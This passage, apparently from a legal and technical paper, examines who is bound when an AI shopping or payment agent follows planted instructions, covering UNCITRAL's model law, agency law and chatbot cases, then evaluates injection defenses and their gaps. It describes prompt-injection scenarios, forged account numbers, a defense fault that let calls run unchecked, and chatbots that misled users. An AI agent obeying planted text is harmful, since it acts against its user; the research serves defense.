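The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a rule of this kind in July 2024, in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law is a template with no force until a country enacts it. This one covers computer systems that can act without a person reviewing each action, and it applies only when someone uses them to make or perform contracts. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide to its meaning. Article 7 has four paragraphs:

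1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies between them.
2. Otherwise, an action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. An unexpected outcome is not enough by itself to defeat attribution.
4. Other law determines the legal consequences of attributing the action to someone.

Under the second paragraph, a court would look for the person with the strongest link to the action. UNCITRAL lists factors that may matter, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, and who benefited. Attribution doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, so the user need not have known about the particular action, and the third paragraph follows for the same reason. A user who objects to an unexpected action must rely on some other rule, such as the law of mistake. All four payments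 of the plumber's invoice would therefore ordinarily be attributed to the user, including the hijacked one in case C and the agent's error in case D.

However, UNCITRAL means something narrower by "attribution" than supporters of the other views do. It explains that Article 7 links a system's output to a person "to the exclusion of the system itself", so nobody can escape a contract by saying the computer made it. The article is not meant to establish which of two people was behind a message, which makes it weak support for the claim that an injected order came from the user rather than the attacker.

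An attacker's victim could even argue that, under the second paragraph, the action belongs to the attacker. Someone who plants a line to make an agent place an order has, in a sense, used the agent for that purpose, and may have had more control over the order than the user did. But UNCITRAL's guide lists "third-party interference" among the problems covered by the next article, which applies only to actions that already belong to one of the parties. This suggests the drafters assumed that an action remains the user's after someone has interfered with it, and that any relief comes afterwards. That is an inference from the guide, though, and a court might not accept it if the interference came from the other party to the contract.

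### The optional exception

Article 8 provides that relief. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

If an agent orders goods at a hundred times their usual price, for example, the seller probably can't enforce the sale. UNCITRAL explains that a user could also dispute a particular term without denying that there is a contract. But the action has to be seriously out of line, so a slightly high price wouldn't qualify. During the drafting, some participants described an unexpected action as one that would have led the user to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms.

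Because both conditions must hold, a user who is the victim of an injection remains bound if the seller had no reason to suspect anything. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business that uses an automated system bears the risk of its output, and Article 8 only softens this. UNCITRAL printed Article 8 in square brackets to mark it as optional, so a country can enact Article 7 without it. Many participants in the drafting thought existing law could already deal with unexpected actions and worried that a special rule would interfere with it.

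The first condition may also become harder to meet as injections become better known. A court would judge what the user could reasonably have expected. UNCITRAL says that information about the system may be relevant, although a user might not understand it. If a provider warns customers that the agent sometimes follows hidden instructions, a seller could argue that the user should have expected trouble. The user could answer that a general warning doesn't make a particular bizarre order foreseeable. The user's argument seems better, since Article 8 refers to the action itself and almost every AI product comes with warnings.

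### Earlier and competing rules

More than 90 countries had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by the time the newer one appeared. Its Article 13 addresses the separate question of whether a message really came from the person named as its sender. A message counts as the sender's if it came from an authorized person or from a system the sender had programmed to operate automatically. The recipient may sometimes treat an impostor's message as genuine, for instance after correctly following a security procedure that both sides had agreed on. This fits a stolen password better than an injection, because an injected agent is still the user's own and sends the order from the user's account. Article 13's exception for errors that the recipient should have noticed influenced Article 8, but it concerns errors in transmission, and an injected order can arrive exactly as the agent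 sent it.

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, comes closest to the pure form of the legal view. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the official commentary treats the acts of someone's "electronic agent" as their own. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it. *Anumati* (2026), a technical paper on consent between agents, describes section 14 as binding the human principal even without their awareness. That goes a little further than the section, which lets a contract form this way but does not exclude the usual defenses, such as fraud. South and colleagues point out that the statute also offers relief to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with an electronic agent that provides no way to correct it. This protects a shopper who types "11"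 instead of "1" on a seller's website, but it does not clearly cover mistakes made by the shopper's own agent.

The European Law Institute (ELI), an association of legal scholars and practitioners, is more generous to consumers. In April 2025 it adopted model rules for what it calls digital assistants (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). Like UNCITRAL's texts, they are not binding on their own. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), the institute's account of a launch event, summarizes them. Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to the assistant's actions, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits attribution to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. The summary mentions no requirement that the seller knew something was wrong, which would be the main difference from UNCITRAL's Article 8.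 At the event, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University raised concerns about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some of the rules might be too rigid and hinder innovation.

Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing on a rule in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms that the European Law Institute has not yet approved. The basic term assigns an action to the party that uses the system, and four optional versions deal with "unexpected outcomes". In one, the user isn't bound by them. In another, the user is released only by giving prompt notice, so the seller soon knows whether an order will stand. A third lets the user object, but the two sides then review the action together,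 which gives the user little protection if the seller refuses to cancel the order.

The parties must also define "unexpected", and their definition affects whether injections are covered. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner note that a broad definition would include third-party interference, whereas the narrowest would cover only surprises that result from a system's capacity to learn. One definition they propose covers any action outside the limits set by the user. It would cover an injected order that exceeded a spending limit, but perhaps not one that stayed under it.

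### Actual and apparent authority

Courts have long dealt with similar disputes about human agents. Agency law distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told it to do, or what it reasonably understands the principal to want. It has apparent authority if the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. If a company gives someone the title of purchasing manager but forbids purchases above $10,000, a supplier who doesn't know about the limit can usually enforce a $15,000 order.

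*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a commentary from Syracuse University, applies this to a shop's chatbot that offered a customer an invalid discount code. The chatbot's scripts correspond to actual authority, but a customer's rights depend on what the shop led customers to believe. With a user's shopping agent, the roles are reversed, and the seller might reasonably trust an order from the user's account with a valid token. If the token has a visible limit of $300, the seller can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $2,000. South and colleagues regard a verifiable chain of authority as the digital equivalent of an agreed security procedure, and it would protect both sides here.

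Planted text can't create apparent authority by itself, because the outsider's belief in the agent's authority has to come from something the principal did. Agency law therefore gives some weight to what the principal permitted, as the authorization view does, but also protects outsiders who couldn't have known the limits.

Scholars disagree about whether agency law applies to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship that both sides agree to. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a human agent consents to the principal's control and owes the principal loyalty, whereas software agrees to nothing. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents under the common law. Kolt cites Shawn Bayern, who argues that agency law needlessly complicates the response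 to unexpected behavior by algorithms, and Simon Chesterman, who thinks it stops being useful where speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. Kolt also mentions a compromise in which agency law becomes more suitable as a system becomes more autonomous.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) proposes using agency law as a list of harms to prevent and goals to meet, rather than applying it directly. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues the opposite, that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. On this view, if a contract would bind a company when its human agent signed it, the company should not escape the contract because it used software instead.

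Whether the law calls the agent a tool or a representative matters mainly when the agent exceeds its instructions, since the user is bound either way while the agent stays within them. Under agency law, an act with neither actual nor apparent authority doesn't bind the principal unless the principal later accepts it. A theory that treats software as a tool has no such limit built in, so the law needs an exception like Article 8. Tang made a related point about the European rules, which describe digital assistants as tools but give them several features of agents.

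### What courts have held

The best-known case on contracts between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 must have known it. The majority reasoned that the program was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input), so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. He had included the extreme price as a fallback and had not expected anyone to trade at it by mistake. The defense failed, and Quoine was liable for reversing the trades. Lord Mance dissented and would have considered how a reasonable trader would have understood the trades on learning of them, which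 is closer to the "should have known" part of Article 8.

The majority's approach is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because the agent's output can vary for the same input and the person who uses it usually had no part in programming it. UNCITRAL considered a related rule, under which a person's state of mind could be inferred from the system's design and the circumstances in which that person used it. UNCITRAL eventually left the matter to judges.

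Courts have been more willing to hold businesses responsible for what their chatbots say. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, contrary to the airline's policy. The airline denied liability for the chatbot's statement, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. According to Schneier on Security's summary, the airline was as responsible for its chatbot's statements as for the rest of its website. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports a similar decision by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, which held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's misrepresentations to consumers and rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party.

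A Chinese court, the Hangzhou Internet Court, reached a different result. Li (2026), in *Can you sue AI for lying?*, describes a user who asked a chatbot about a university and received details of a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised him compensation. The court rejected his claim. According to City News Service, it held that AI has no legal capacity and can't express an intention, so the chatbot's promise was not a binding offer from the provider. UNCITRAL also assumes that software has no will of its own, but concludes that its actions belong to whoever uses it. The two positions are compatible if the provider was not using the chatbot to offer compensation, since Article 7 covers only someone who uses the system "for that purpose". An airline that uses a chatbot to answer questions about fares is in a different position, because giving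 those answers is what it uses the chatbot for.

None of these disputes involved an injection. The chatbots produced the false statements on their own, so the disputes are closer to case D than to case C. They are good evidence that a business can't disown its software just because the software was wrong, but weaker evidence about cases where a stranger deceives a consumer's agent.

### One purchase with two possible attackers

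Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to buy one water pump for about $200. While shopping, the agent reads a hidden instruction for AI systems to order ten, and it orders ten for $2,000. In one version of this case, the seller put the instruction on its own product page. In the other, a prankster put it on a repair forum without the seller's knowledge.

The agent behaves in the same way in both versions, and a counterfactual test would point to planted text each time. The homeowner authorized only one pump in either version. The rules discussed above would treat the order roughly as follows:

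| Rule | The seller planted the line | A stranger planted the line |
|---|---|---|
| UNCITRAL Article 7 alone | Probably the homeowner's order, but other law on fraud or mistake may cancel it | The homeowner's order |
| Article 7 with Article 8 | The seller can't rely on the order | The seller can rely on it, unless ten pumps should have made it suspicious |
| Article 13 of the 1996 law | The homeowner's order, subject to other law | The homeowner's order |
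| US act | A contract can form, but the homeowner may plead fraud or mistake | A contract can form, with no clear relief in the act |
| European Law Institute's Article 22 | Probably not the homeowner's order | Probably not the homeowner's order |
| Apparent authority | None, because the seller knew the truth | Depends on what the homeowner led the seller to believe |

The first version is easier. A seller that plants an instruction to order ten pumps knows that buyers want fewer, so the second condition of Article 8 is met, and the first should be too. The reasoning in *Quoine* supports the same result, since the person who wrote the text knew what it would do. The arguments for binding the user also lose their force, because a seller that caused the problem has no claim to protection from it. Even so, the homeowner may have to rely on general rules about fraud. Busch (2026), in *Agentic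 AI and Consumer Protection*, finds no provision in EU consumer law that protects AI agents themselves from manipulation, although there are well-developed rules against designs that manipulate humans.

In the second version, one of two innocent people has to bear the loss. Under Article 8, the result depends on what the seller could see. An order of ten pumps for a family home might look odd enough that the seller should check it, while the same order from a plumbing company would not. The European rule seems to make the seller bear the loss unless it can recover the money from the assistant's supplier. Busch, who specifically mentions injections, notes that EU consumer law gives little guidance on how to divide this risk between the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader.

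When the user objects may matter as much as who was at fault. If the homeowner objects before the pumps leave the warehouse, canceling nine of them costs the seller very little. After delivery, someone has to pay for shipping and returns. Requiring prompt notice would resolve many of these cases more cheaply than investigating who planted the line. UNCITRAL leaves the burden of proving an injection to national rules of evidence. A transfer of money with no purchase behind it may fall under separate rules on unauthorized payments.

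### Contracts, harm and crime

Whether the homeowner is bound to buy ten pumps is a question of contract. Suppose the planted line had instead made the agent send malicious software to everyone in the homeowner's address book. The recipients have no contract with the homeowner, so Article 7 doesn't apply. To recover their losses from the homeowner, they would normally have to show carelessness, such as giving the agent access it didn't need or ignoring signs that something had gone wrong. They might also have a claim against the provider if the agent was defective. *Moffatt* wasn't decided as a contract claim either, since the customer won damages for a misleading statement rather than enforcement of a promise.

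Under agency law, a principal's liability for harm done by an agent depends partly on how much control the principal has over it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses Kolt's warning that an operator could avoid liability by failing to control its agent. The paper proposes that every agent engaged in significant economic activity be registered to a recognized legal person. Victims would then know whom to sue, but a court would still have to decide whether that person should pay for harm the agent caused by following a third party's instructions.

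For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove that the accused intended the act, knew about it, or knowingly took a risk. A homeowner who asked for a pump and never saw the planted line had no such state of mind. The person who wrote the line may well have had it, and many legal systems already treat someone who commits a crime through an unwitting human as the offender. Article 7 disregards the user's state of mind, so a court could hold the homeowner to the order without implying guilt, and another court could convict the person who wrote the line for causing it.

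## Does reliance on outside content show that an action was not the principal's?

Most legal exceptions for unexpected orders help a user only if someone can show that the agent departed from what the user wanted. The causal and authorization views differ on whether heavy influence from outside text is evidence of such a departure.

Ordinary attack tests don't help much in choosing between the views, because the outside text, the agent's action and the user's permission all differ between a harmless run and an attack. A change in a score could reflect any of them. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these three factors.

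### Moving one value

They first checked whether the problem comes up in harmless benchmark tasks. In 29 sensitive decisions, such as sending money, the user's request had more influence than outside text 75% of the time when the user had supplied the necessary value, but only 17% of the time when the agent had to look it up. The 95% confidence interval for this gap is wide, from 16 to 94 percentage points, because there were so few decisions. Runs by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a gap in the same direction, though the intervals for those gaps include zero.

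These tasks differed in other ways too, so Ahad and colleagues wrote 24 matched cases. There were six each for sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack. A payment case looks roughly like this, with invented account numbers:

| Version | User's request | Account number comes from | Payment | Authorized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User supplies the value | "Pay Alice at account 123" | The request | Alice, account 123 | Yes |
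| Tool supplies the value | "Pay Alice" | A banking tool | Alice, account 123 | Yes |
| Unauthorized | "Pay Alice" | Tool output | Mallory, account 999 | No |

The user has permitted the same payment, and the money goes to the same account, whether the account number comes from the request or from the tool. A measure of authorization should therefore give the same result in both cases, but a different result if the payment goes to Mallory.

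The measure they tested was a reconstruction of CausalArmor's score. In the notation used earlier, it is the influence of the user's request minus the influence of the outside source:

$$M = \bar\Delta_U - \bar\Delta_S$$

A lower $M$ looks more like an attack, and CausalArmor flags the source when $M < \tau$. The models Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B calculated the scores.

When the value moved to the tool, the score moved toward "attack" in all 24 cases with both models. It fell by an average of 1.18 with Llama (95% interval 1.08 to 1.28) and 1.01 with Gemma (0.88 to 1.15). With Llama, the request's influence fell by 0.43 and the tool's rose by 0.75, and almost all of the change came from the moved value. At the default threshold of zero, the move changed at least one "allow" to a "flag" in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma, and it never changed a "flag" to an "allow".

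The score worked as a measure of influence, since it followed the account number to its new source. It also contained some information about attacks, since unauthorized actions scored lower than authorized ones that used a tool, by an average of 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. But the average shift from the harmless move was larger than the shift from the loss of authorization, at 0.65 with Llama and 0.50 with Gemma. The harmless move had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 with Gemma.

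Comparing sizes may slightly understate the score's usefulness, because in the unauthorized version the tool output already has a lot of influence before anything goes wrong, which leaves less room for it to gain more. The overlap between the two groups of scores is the more serious problem for a guardrail. Ahad and colleagues tried every possible threshold, and those that flagged no authorized actions caught at most 12 of 48 unauthorized ones with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma. A threshold of zero flagged 75% of unauthorized actions and 62.5% of authorized ones with Llama, and 92% and 73% with Gemma.

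CausalArmor doesn't block an action it flags, so these false alarms may do little harm. The reconstruction started cleaning the text in 18 of 26 harmless decisions, and each cleaning took about 2.4 seconds. Ahad and colleagues didn't show that any of those tasks failed as a result.

### Facts and control

He and colleagues have a good reply to this part of the study, because they never held that reliance on outside text is suspicious in itself. AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to keep facts, such as an account number, and weaken only the text that steers the agent. CausalArmor's score can't make that distinction. The result in all 24 cases therefore counts against a measure of total influence, but not against the distinction between facts and control.

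Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard itself on the 24 cases, with 240 trials for each type of action. The table distinguishes between calls that passed because the replay repeated them exactly and calls that went to the language-model judge.

| | Authorized actions | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically | 70 of 240 (29.2%) | 138 of 240 (57.5%) |
| Went to the judge | 169 of 240 (70.4%) | 101 of 240 (42.1%) |
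| Blocked once judged | 112 of 169 (66.3%) | 86 of 101 (85.1%) |
| Blocked overall | 113 of 240 (47.1%) | 87 of 240 (36.3%) |

The judge was stricter with unauthorized actions, but fewer of them reached it. Overall, AttriGuard blocked unauthorized actions 10.8 percentage points less often than authorized ones, with an interval from 36.3 points less often to 14.6 points more often. The study is too small to show that AttriGuard blocks authorized actions more often, but it gives reason to doubt that the replay separates facts from control as cleanly as the theory requires.

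An unauthorized payment can pass automatically only if the agent proposes it again after AttriGuard has weakened the text. Ahad and colleagues couldn't establish whether the conflicting instruction caused the agent to do this. It may have, because a sentence reporting that the money should go to Mallory still contains Mallory's name and account number, which an agent looking for a recipient could use. The judge would be unlikely to stop such a payment, because He and colleagues instruct it to treat whatever the replay produced as safe.

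A task doesn't end when a guardrail stops the agent, so Ahad and colleagues also let agents run to completion. They ran 14 benchmark tasks under three conditions, with and without AttriGuard, and repeated each combination five times, for 420 runs.

| Outside text | Unauthorized outcome, without → with AttriGuard | Authorized outcome, without → with AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 0% → 0% | 58.6% → 50.0% |
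| Agrees with the user | 0% → 0% | 85.7% → 74.3% |
| Conflicts with the user | 24.3% → 2.9% | 54.3% → 67.1% |

This is a better result for AttriGuard. The interval for the fall in unauthorized outcomes (4 to 43 points) excludes zero, but the interval for the rise in authorized outcomes (−11 to +39 points) includes it. Before the experiment, Ahad and colleagues predicted that AttriGuard would harm authorized outcomes more when the outside text conflicted with the user than when it agreed. The opposite happened, by 24 points.

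The agent's behavior after a block explains much of the gap between the two experiments. When the text conflicted with the user, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked nine authorized proposals, and the user lost the intended outcome all nine times, apparently because the agent had no better action to take instead.

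The live runs also exposed a fault in the tested version of AttriGuard. If every result in a batch of tool calls came back empty, as happens after a block, the next batch could run without the usual check. Of 168 sensitive calls in the defended runs, 18 ran unchecked this way. Fifteen of these were authorized, but two produced the unauthorized outcome. Only two defended runs ended in that outcome, so the fault probably accounts for both. A small patch restored the check, so the fault is only weak evidence against the causal view.

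The study has more important limits. It used 24 constructed cases, which can't show how often honest actions look like attacks in daily use. The unauthorized actions were also supplied for scoring, and a real agent might never have chosen them. No code for CausalArmor was available, so the study used a reconstruction, which let through 3.4% of attacks, compared with the 0.29% that CausalArmor's developers reported. The live test used a single fixed conflicting instruction, with no attacker adjusting it. The study is good evidence that an influence score can't replace a permission, but much weaker evidence of how well AttriGuard or CausalArmor would protect a real user.

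The distinction between facts and control also fails when a false fact steers the agent, as with the forged account number on an invoice. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a program between the agent and its tools alters a result after the tool has run correctly. For example, an agent might ask which store had the highest revenue and receive altered data with no error message or instruction. Its goal hasn't changed, but its answer may be wrong. If the user had told it to pay a bonus to that store's manager, whoever altered the data could choose who received the bonus. AttriGuard would have no steering to weaken, because the user had already made the payment depend on the fact.

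### Judging permission as well as influence

Another option is to use influence only to find the text worth examining. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's attention weights, which indicate how much it draws on each word, to pick out three passages of about 210 tokens that shaped the proposed action. A monitor model then reads those passages together with the user's task, the action and a list of rules. Under the rules, text that takes control away from the user's task is an injection, but harmless instructions that the task requires are not.

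On AgentDojo, at most 1% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded, and the agent completed 71% of harmless tasks, down from 73%. Wang and colleagues also gave the monitor the whole context without measuring influence. At most 1% of attacks still succeeded, and the agent completed 70% of tasks, so the rules evidently accounted for nearly all of the protection there. Measuring influence helped more with long documents, such as a set of code files where it cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 10% to 3%.

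In Ahad and colleagues' matched cases, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorized actions and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones when the outside text agreed with the user. This separated the two groups much better than any threshold on the influence score did. But when the outside text conflicted with the user, AgentWatcher flagged all 24 authorized actions and all 24 unauthorized ones.

Wang and colleagues built AgentWatcher to detect malicious instructions in the context, and the context did contain a conflicting one, so this isn't exactly a mistake. But the presence of such an instruction doesn't determine whose action it was. If the agent in case C ignores the planted line and pays the plumber, the payment is still the user's, however obvious the attempted attack. Ahad and colleagues also ran AgentWatcher on 200 inputs containing attacks. Attack success fell from 16% to 0%, but task completion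 fell from 60% to 28%. In their setup, a flag canceled the pending call and removed earlier tool results, so the agent had to continue without information it may have needed.

The written rules can also be too permissive. Wang and colleagues suggest that if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email shouldn't count as an injection. But asking an agent to read an email is different from asking it to follow the email's instructions. Under this rule, Alice could ask for the user's bank statements and the monitor wouldn't flag the request.

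### When the user hands over the choice

In the matched cases, the user always chose Alice, and the agent only had to find her account number. Many requests leave more open than that. *AgentDyn* (2026) presents a benchmark in which every task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction it finds along the way. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the benchmark's 60 tasks by how much the user left out: 18 are fully specified, 30 leave an argument open, and 12 leave open what the agent should do. The developers deliberately chose open-ended tasks, so these shares don't show how people usually use agents.

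Defenses on both sides perform poorly on such tasks. AgentWatcher stopped every attack in a test on AgentDyn with GPT-4o, but the agent completed only 48.3% of tasks, and Wang and colleagues concede that harmless instructions can be inherently hard to tell from malicious ones. CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks, according to *AutoDojo*. AgentDyn's developers recorded no completed tasks with CaMeL on any model, whereas *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reported completion rates of 25% and 49%. These results vary so much that they probably depend a good deal on who writes the policies.

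He and colleagues exclude from their claims the extreme case they call pure explicit delegation, in which the user lets text that an attacker can edit fully determine the action or argument the attacker wants. Their example is a to-do list that strangers can edit. They also exclude attacks that affect only the agent's written answers. The two exclusions removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases from their AgentDojo tests. AttriGuard's perfect score against static attacks on that benchmark applies to the remaining 882 attack cases.

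Whether a case falls under the exclusion depends on the attacker's goal as well as the user's request. If the user asks the agent to email either Alice or Bob depending on the language of a web page, He and colleagues still count an email to Carol as an attack. But if a French page means the email goes to Bob, an attacker who owns the page and wants that result can translate the page into French, and the agent would be doing what the user asked.

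Less extreme delegation also causes errors, but in opposite directions for the two causal tests. He and colleagues acknowledge that the more a user leaves to outside text, the less extra steering an attacker needs, which makes AttriGuard more likely to let an attack through. CausalArmor's score reacts to all influence, so it becomes more likely to flag legitimate work. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes a different system from AgentSentry, records whether each argument came from the user, a trusted source or an untrusted one. Ahad and colleagues report that its developers also found harmless actions whose arguments came entirely from untrusted text.

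Requests can be put on a rough scale by how much they leave to others:

| Request | What outside text may settle | Clearly not permitted | Where doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay $200 to account 123" | Nothing | Another account or amount | Almost nowhere |
| "Pay my latest electricity bill" | The amount and the account | A second payment to someone else | Whether the bill is genuine |
| "Email Alice if the page is in English, otherwise Bob" | Which of the two gets the email | An email to Carol | Whether the user meant to trust the page's owner |
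| "Do what Alice asked in her email" | The task | A task set by someone else | How much Alice may ask for |
| "Complete the to-do list in this file" | The task, and in effect who sets it | Perhaps only something extreme | Almost everywhere |

Different parts of one action can fall at different points on the scale. A user may name the recipient of an email but leave its text to the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could then keep the recipient and insert a phishing advertisement into the message.

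Let $P$ be the set of actions the user has permitted, $q$ the request, $w$ the relevant facts about the world and $c$ the text the agent reads. When the user asks the agent to pay a fixed account, $P$ depends only on the request, written $P(q)$, and no outsider can change it. In the examples of the electricity bill and the choice between Alice and Bob, $P$ also depends on the facts, written $P(q, w)$. A forged bill changes $c$ and can hide the power company's real account number from the agent, but it doesn't change which account the user agreed to pay. There is still a right answer, even if nobody could find it from $c$ alone.

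With the to-do list, the permission is closer to $P(q, c)$. Anyone who adds text appears to add a permission, and an attacker's entry has the same standing as the user's own. A complete record of the agent's run wouldn't resolve this, because the user hasn't decided whose entries count.

Even then, the permission has limits. A house-sitter who finds "empty the savings account" on a list of chores would call the owner, and most people would say the owner never agreed to it. People would disagree about whether the owner had agreed to "buy a $300 lawnmower". The request to do what Alice asked lies in between. The user has chosen to trust Alice, which rules out a stranger's instructions, but Alice could still ask for more than the user had in mind.

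Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, built a defense for the middle of this scale. They argue that treating outside text purely as data fails when the user has asked the agent to act on it. For example, an agent told to do what Alice asked would have nothing to do. Their system, ARGUS, records which text and earlier actions led to each proposed action, and a model labels passages of that text as legitimate or anomalous. If one of the action's arguments depends on an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the legitimate passages alone would support the action. It also checks every sensitive action against limits that a model derives from the user's request. In one example, the electricity bill contains a hidden note telling the agent to send the same amount again as a "service charge". The legitimate parts of the bill support the first payment but not the second.

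Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on 320 attacks, all in tasks where the agent needed outside text to decide what to do. On GPT-4o-mini, ARGUS reduced attack success from 28.8% to 3.8%, but it also reduced completion of harmless tasks from 92.5% to 87.5%. Attack success rose to 25.0% when they treated each document as entirely legitimate, to 11.2% when they removed the check on whether legitimate text was sufficient, and to 8.1% when ARGUS compared actions with the user's bare request instead of the limits. Attackers who knew how ARGUS worked succeeded 5.9% of the time, and 15% when they used messages between agents.

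These results suggest that provenance and permission are more useful together than apart. A model still has to make the hard judgment of which passages are legitimate, and a forged bill with a plausible account number and no odd note would give it little evidence of the forgery. ARGUS also didn't improve task completion under attack, where the agent completed 34.1% of tasks with ARGUS and 38.4% without it.

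### An experiment to decide the question

Each side can already cite a defense that worked without the other side's component. In a test by He and colleagues, AttriGuard ran without its judge and allowed a call only if the replay contained an exact match, which is close to a pure causal test. On GPT-4.1-mini, no attack succeeded, and task completion fell from 71% to 65%. AgentWatcher performed almost as well on AgentDojo without its measure of influence. But AgentDojo's standard attacks both lack permission and contain a strong command, so checking for either one is enough to catch them.

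A fair contest would vary the two separately, as Ahad and colleagues did with the source of a value. The most informative cases would be those where the views make different predictions:

- authorized actions that depend on an outside instruction, such as a website telling the agent to fetch a login code from the user's email
- unauthorized actions that need no outside instruction, such as a payment to a forged account number on an otherwise ordinary invoice.

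Researchers would run the causal replay alone, a permission check alone, and both together, using the developers' own code and actions the agents chose themselves. If the causal view is right, the replay alone should allow the login and stop the forged payment. If the authorization view is right, the replay should tend to get both wrong, because it responds to instructions rather than permission. The permission check should do better on the login, but it would also miss the forged payment unless it had an independent record of the plumber's account, and in that case both views would need someone to verify the facts.

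The experiment would need more than 24 cases. The interval for AttriGuard's overall result extends about 25 points either side of the estimate, and narrowing that to 10 points would take roughly 150 matched cases. The experiment would also have to check directly whether the user got the authorized result, since a benchmark's ordinary success score can miss this. In Ahad and colleagues' live runs, 13 of 420 passed the task check although the authorized effect was lost. They also had three models redo single decisions from earlier runs, then replayed the original later steps. In 23 of 78 combinations of model and decision, the task still passed although the redone action had a different effect. The model had called the right tool in 22 of those 23.

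The researchers would have no correct answers to check against for requests like the to-do list. They could ask users in advance which entries an agent should carry out and whose entries it should accept. If users who gave the same instruction disagreed about the lawnmower, the wording of the instruction would not be enough to determine whose purchase it was.

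## Do the effects of an action reveal who instructed it?

Often the effect of an action is all that everyone involved can see. For example, money has arrived in an account, private code has appeared on a forum, or a server has received thousands of strange requests. The user's exact words and the text the agent read may be lost, or only one side may have them. It's then natural to work backwards from the effect to whoever would have wanted it.

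### The argument from who benefits

There is a good case for inferring who instructed an action from its effects. People use agents for their own advantage, and very few would ask one to send their savings to a stranger, which is what a thief wants. When a user loses money and a stranger gains it, a planted instruction would explain both, while an honest request from the user would explain neither. Error is also a poor explanation. Many account numbers contain check digits, so most wrong numbers don't work, and one that does is unlikely to belong to someone ready to withdraw the money at once.

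The argument is less reliable for identifying which stranger was responsible. In the earlier example of the agent that ordered ten water pumps instead of one, the seller gained from the nine extra pumps whether the seller planted the line, a prankster did, or the agent got the quantity wrong by mistake. Many injections also benefit nobody. Most of those that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web tried to disrupt the system reading them, so a garbled report that helps no one could still be the result of an injection.

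### What Bayes' rule permits

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an effect should change one's mind. Let $I$ mean that a third party's planted text led to the action, and let $E$ be the effect. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(I \mid E)}{P(\neg I \mid E)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\neg I)} \times \frac{P(E \mid I)}{P(E \mid \neg I)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the effect is with and without an injection. If the effect is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and observing the effect doesn't change the probability of an injection, even if the effect looks alarming.

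If 1% of the payments of some kind result from an injection, the prior odds are 1 to 99. An effect that is 50 times as likely with an injection as without one raises those odds to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%, so the payment is still more likely to have some other explanation. With a prior of 0.1%, the same effect gives a probability of about 5%, and with a prior of 10%, about 85%. Raising the probability from 1% to 95% would require an effect roughly 1,900 times as likely with an injection as without one.

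Nobody seems to know the right prior probability that a payment came from an injected instruction. Injections are rare on web pages, which would suggest a very low prior, but a thief who emails an invoice picks a target with money to send, which would suggest a higher one. Two investigators could therefore agree on all the evidence about a payment and still disagree about its source because they started from different priors.

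The denominator causes more trouble than the prior. "No injection" covers at least two possibilities, that the user wanted the effect ($U$) and that the agent went wrong by itself ($M$):

$$P(E \mid \neg I) = P(E \mid U)\,P(U \mid \neg I) + P(E \mid M)\,P(M \mid \neg I)$$

The argument from who benefits usually compares injection with $U$ alone. Very few users ask an agent to pay a stranger, so this comparison makes injection look nearly certain. But if agents sometimes cause the same effect unprompted, the second term can be much larger than the first, which lowers the ratio.

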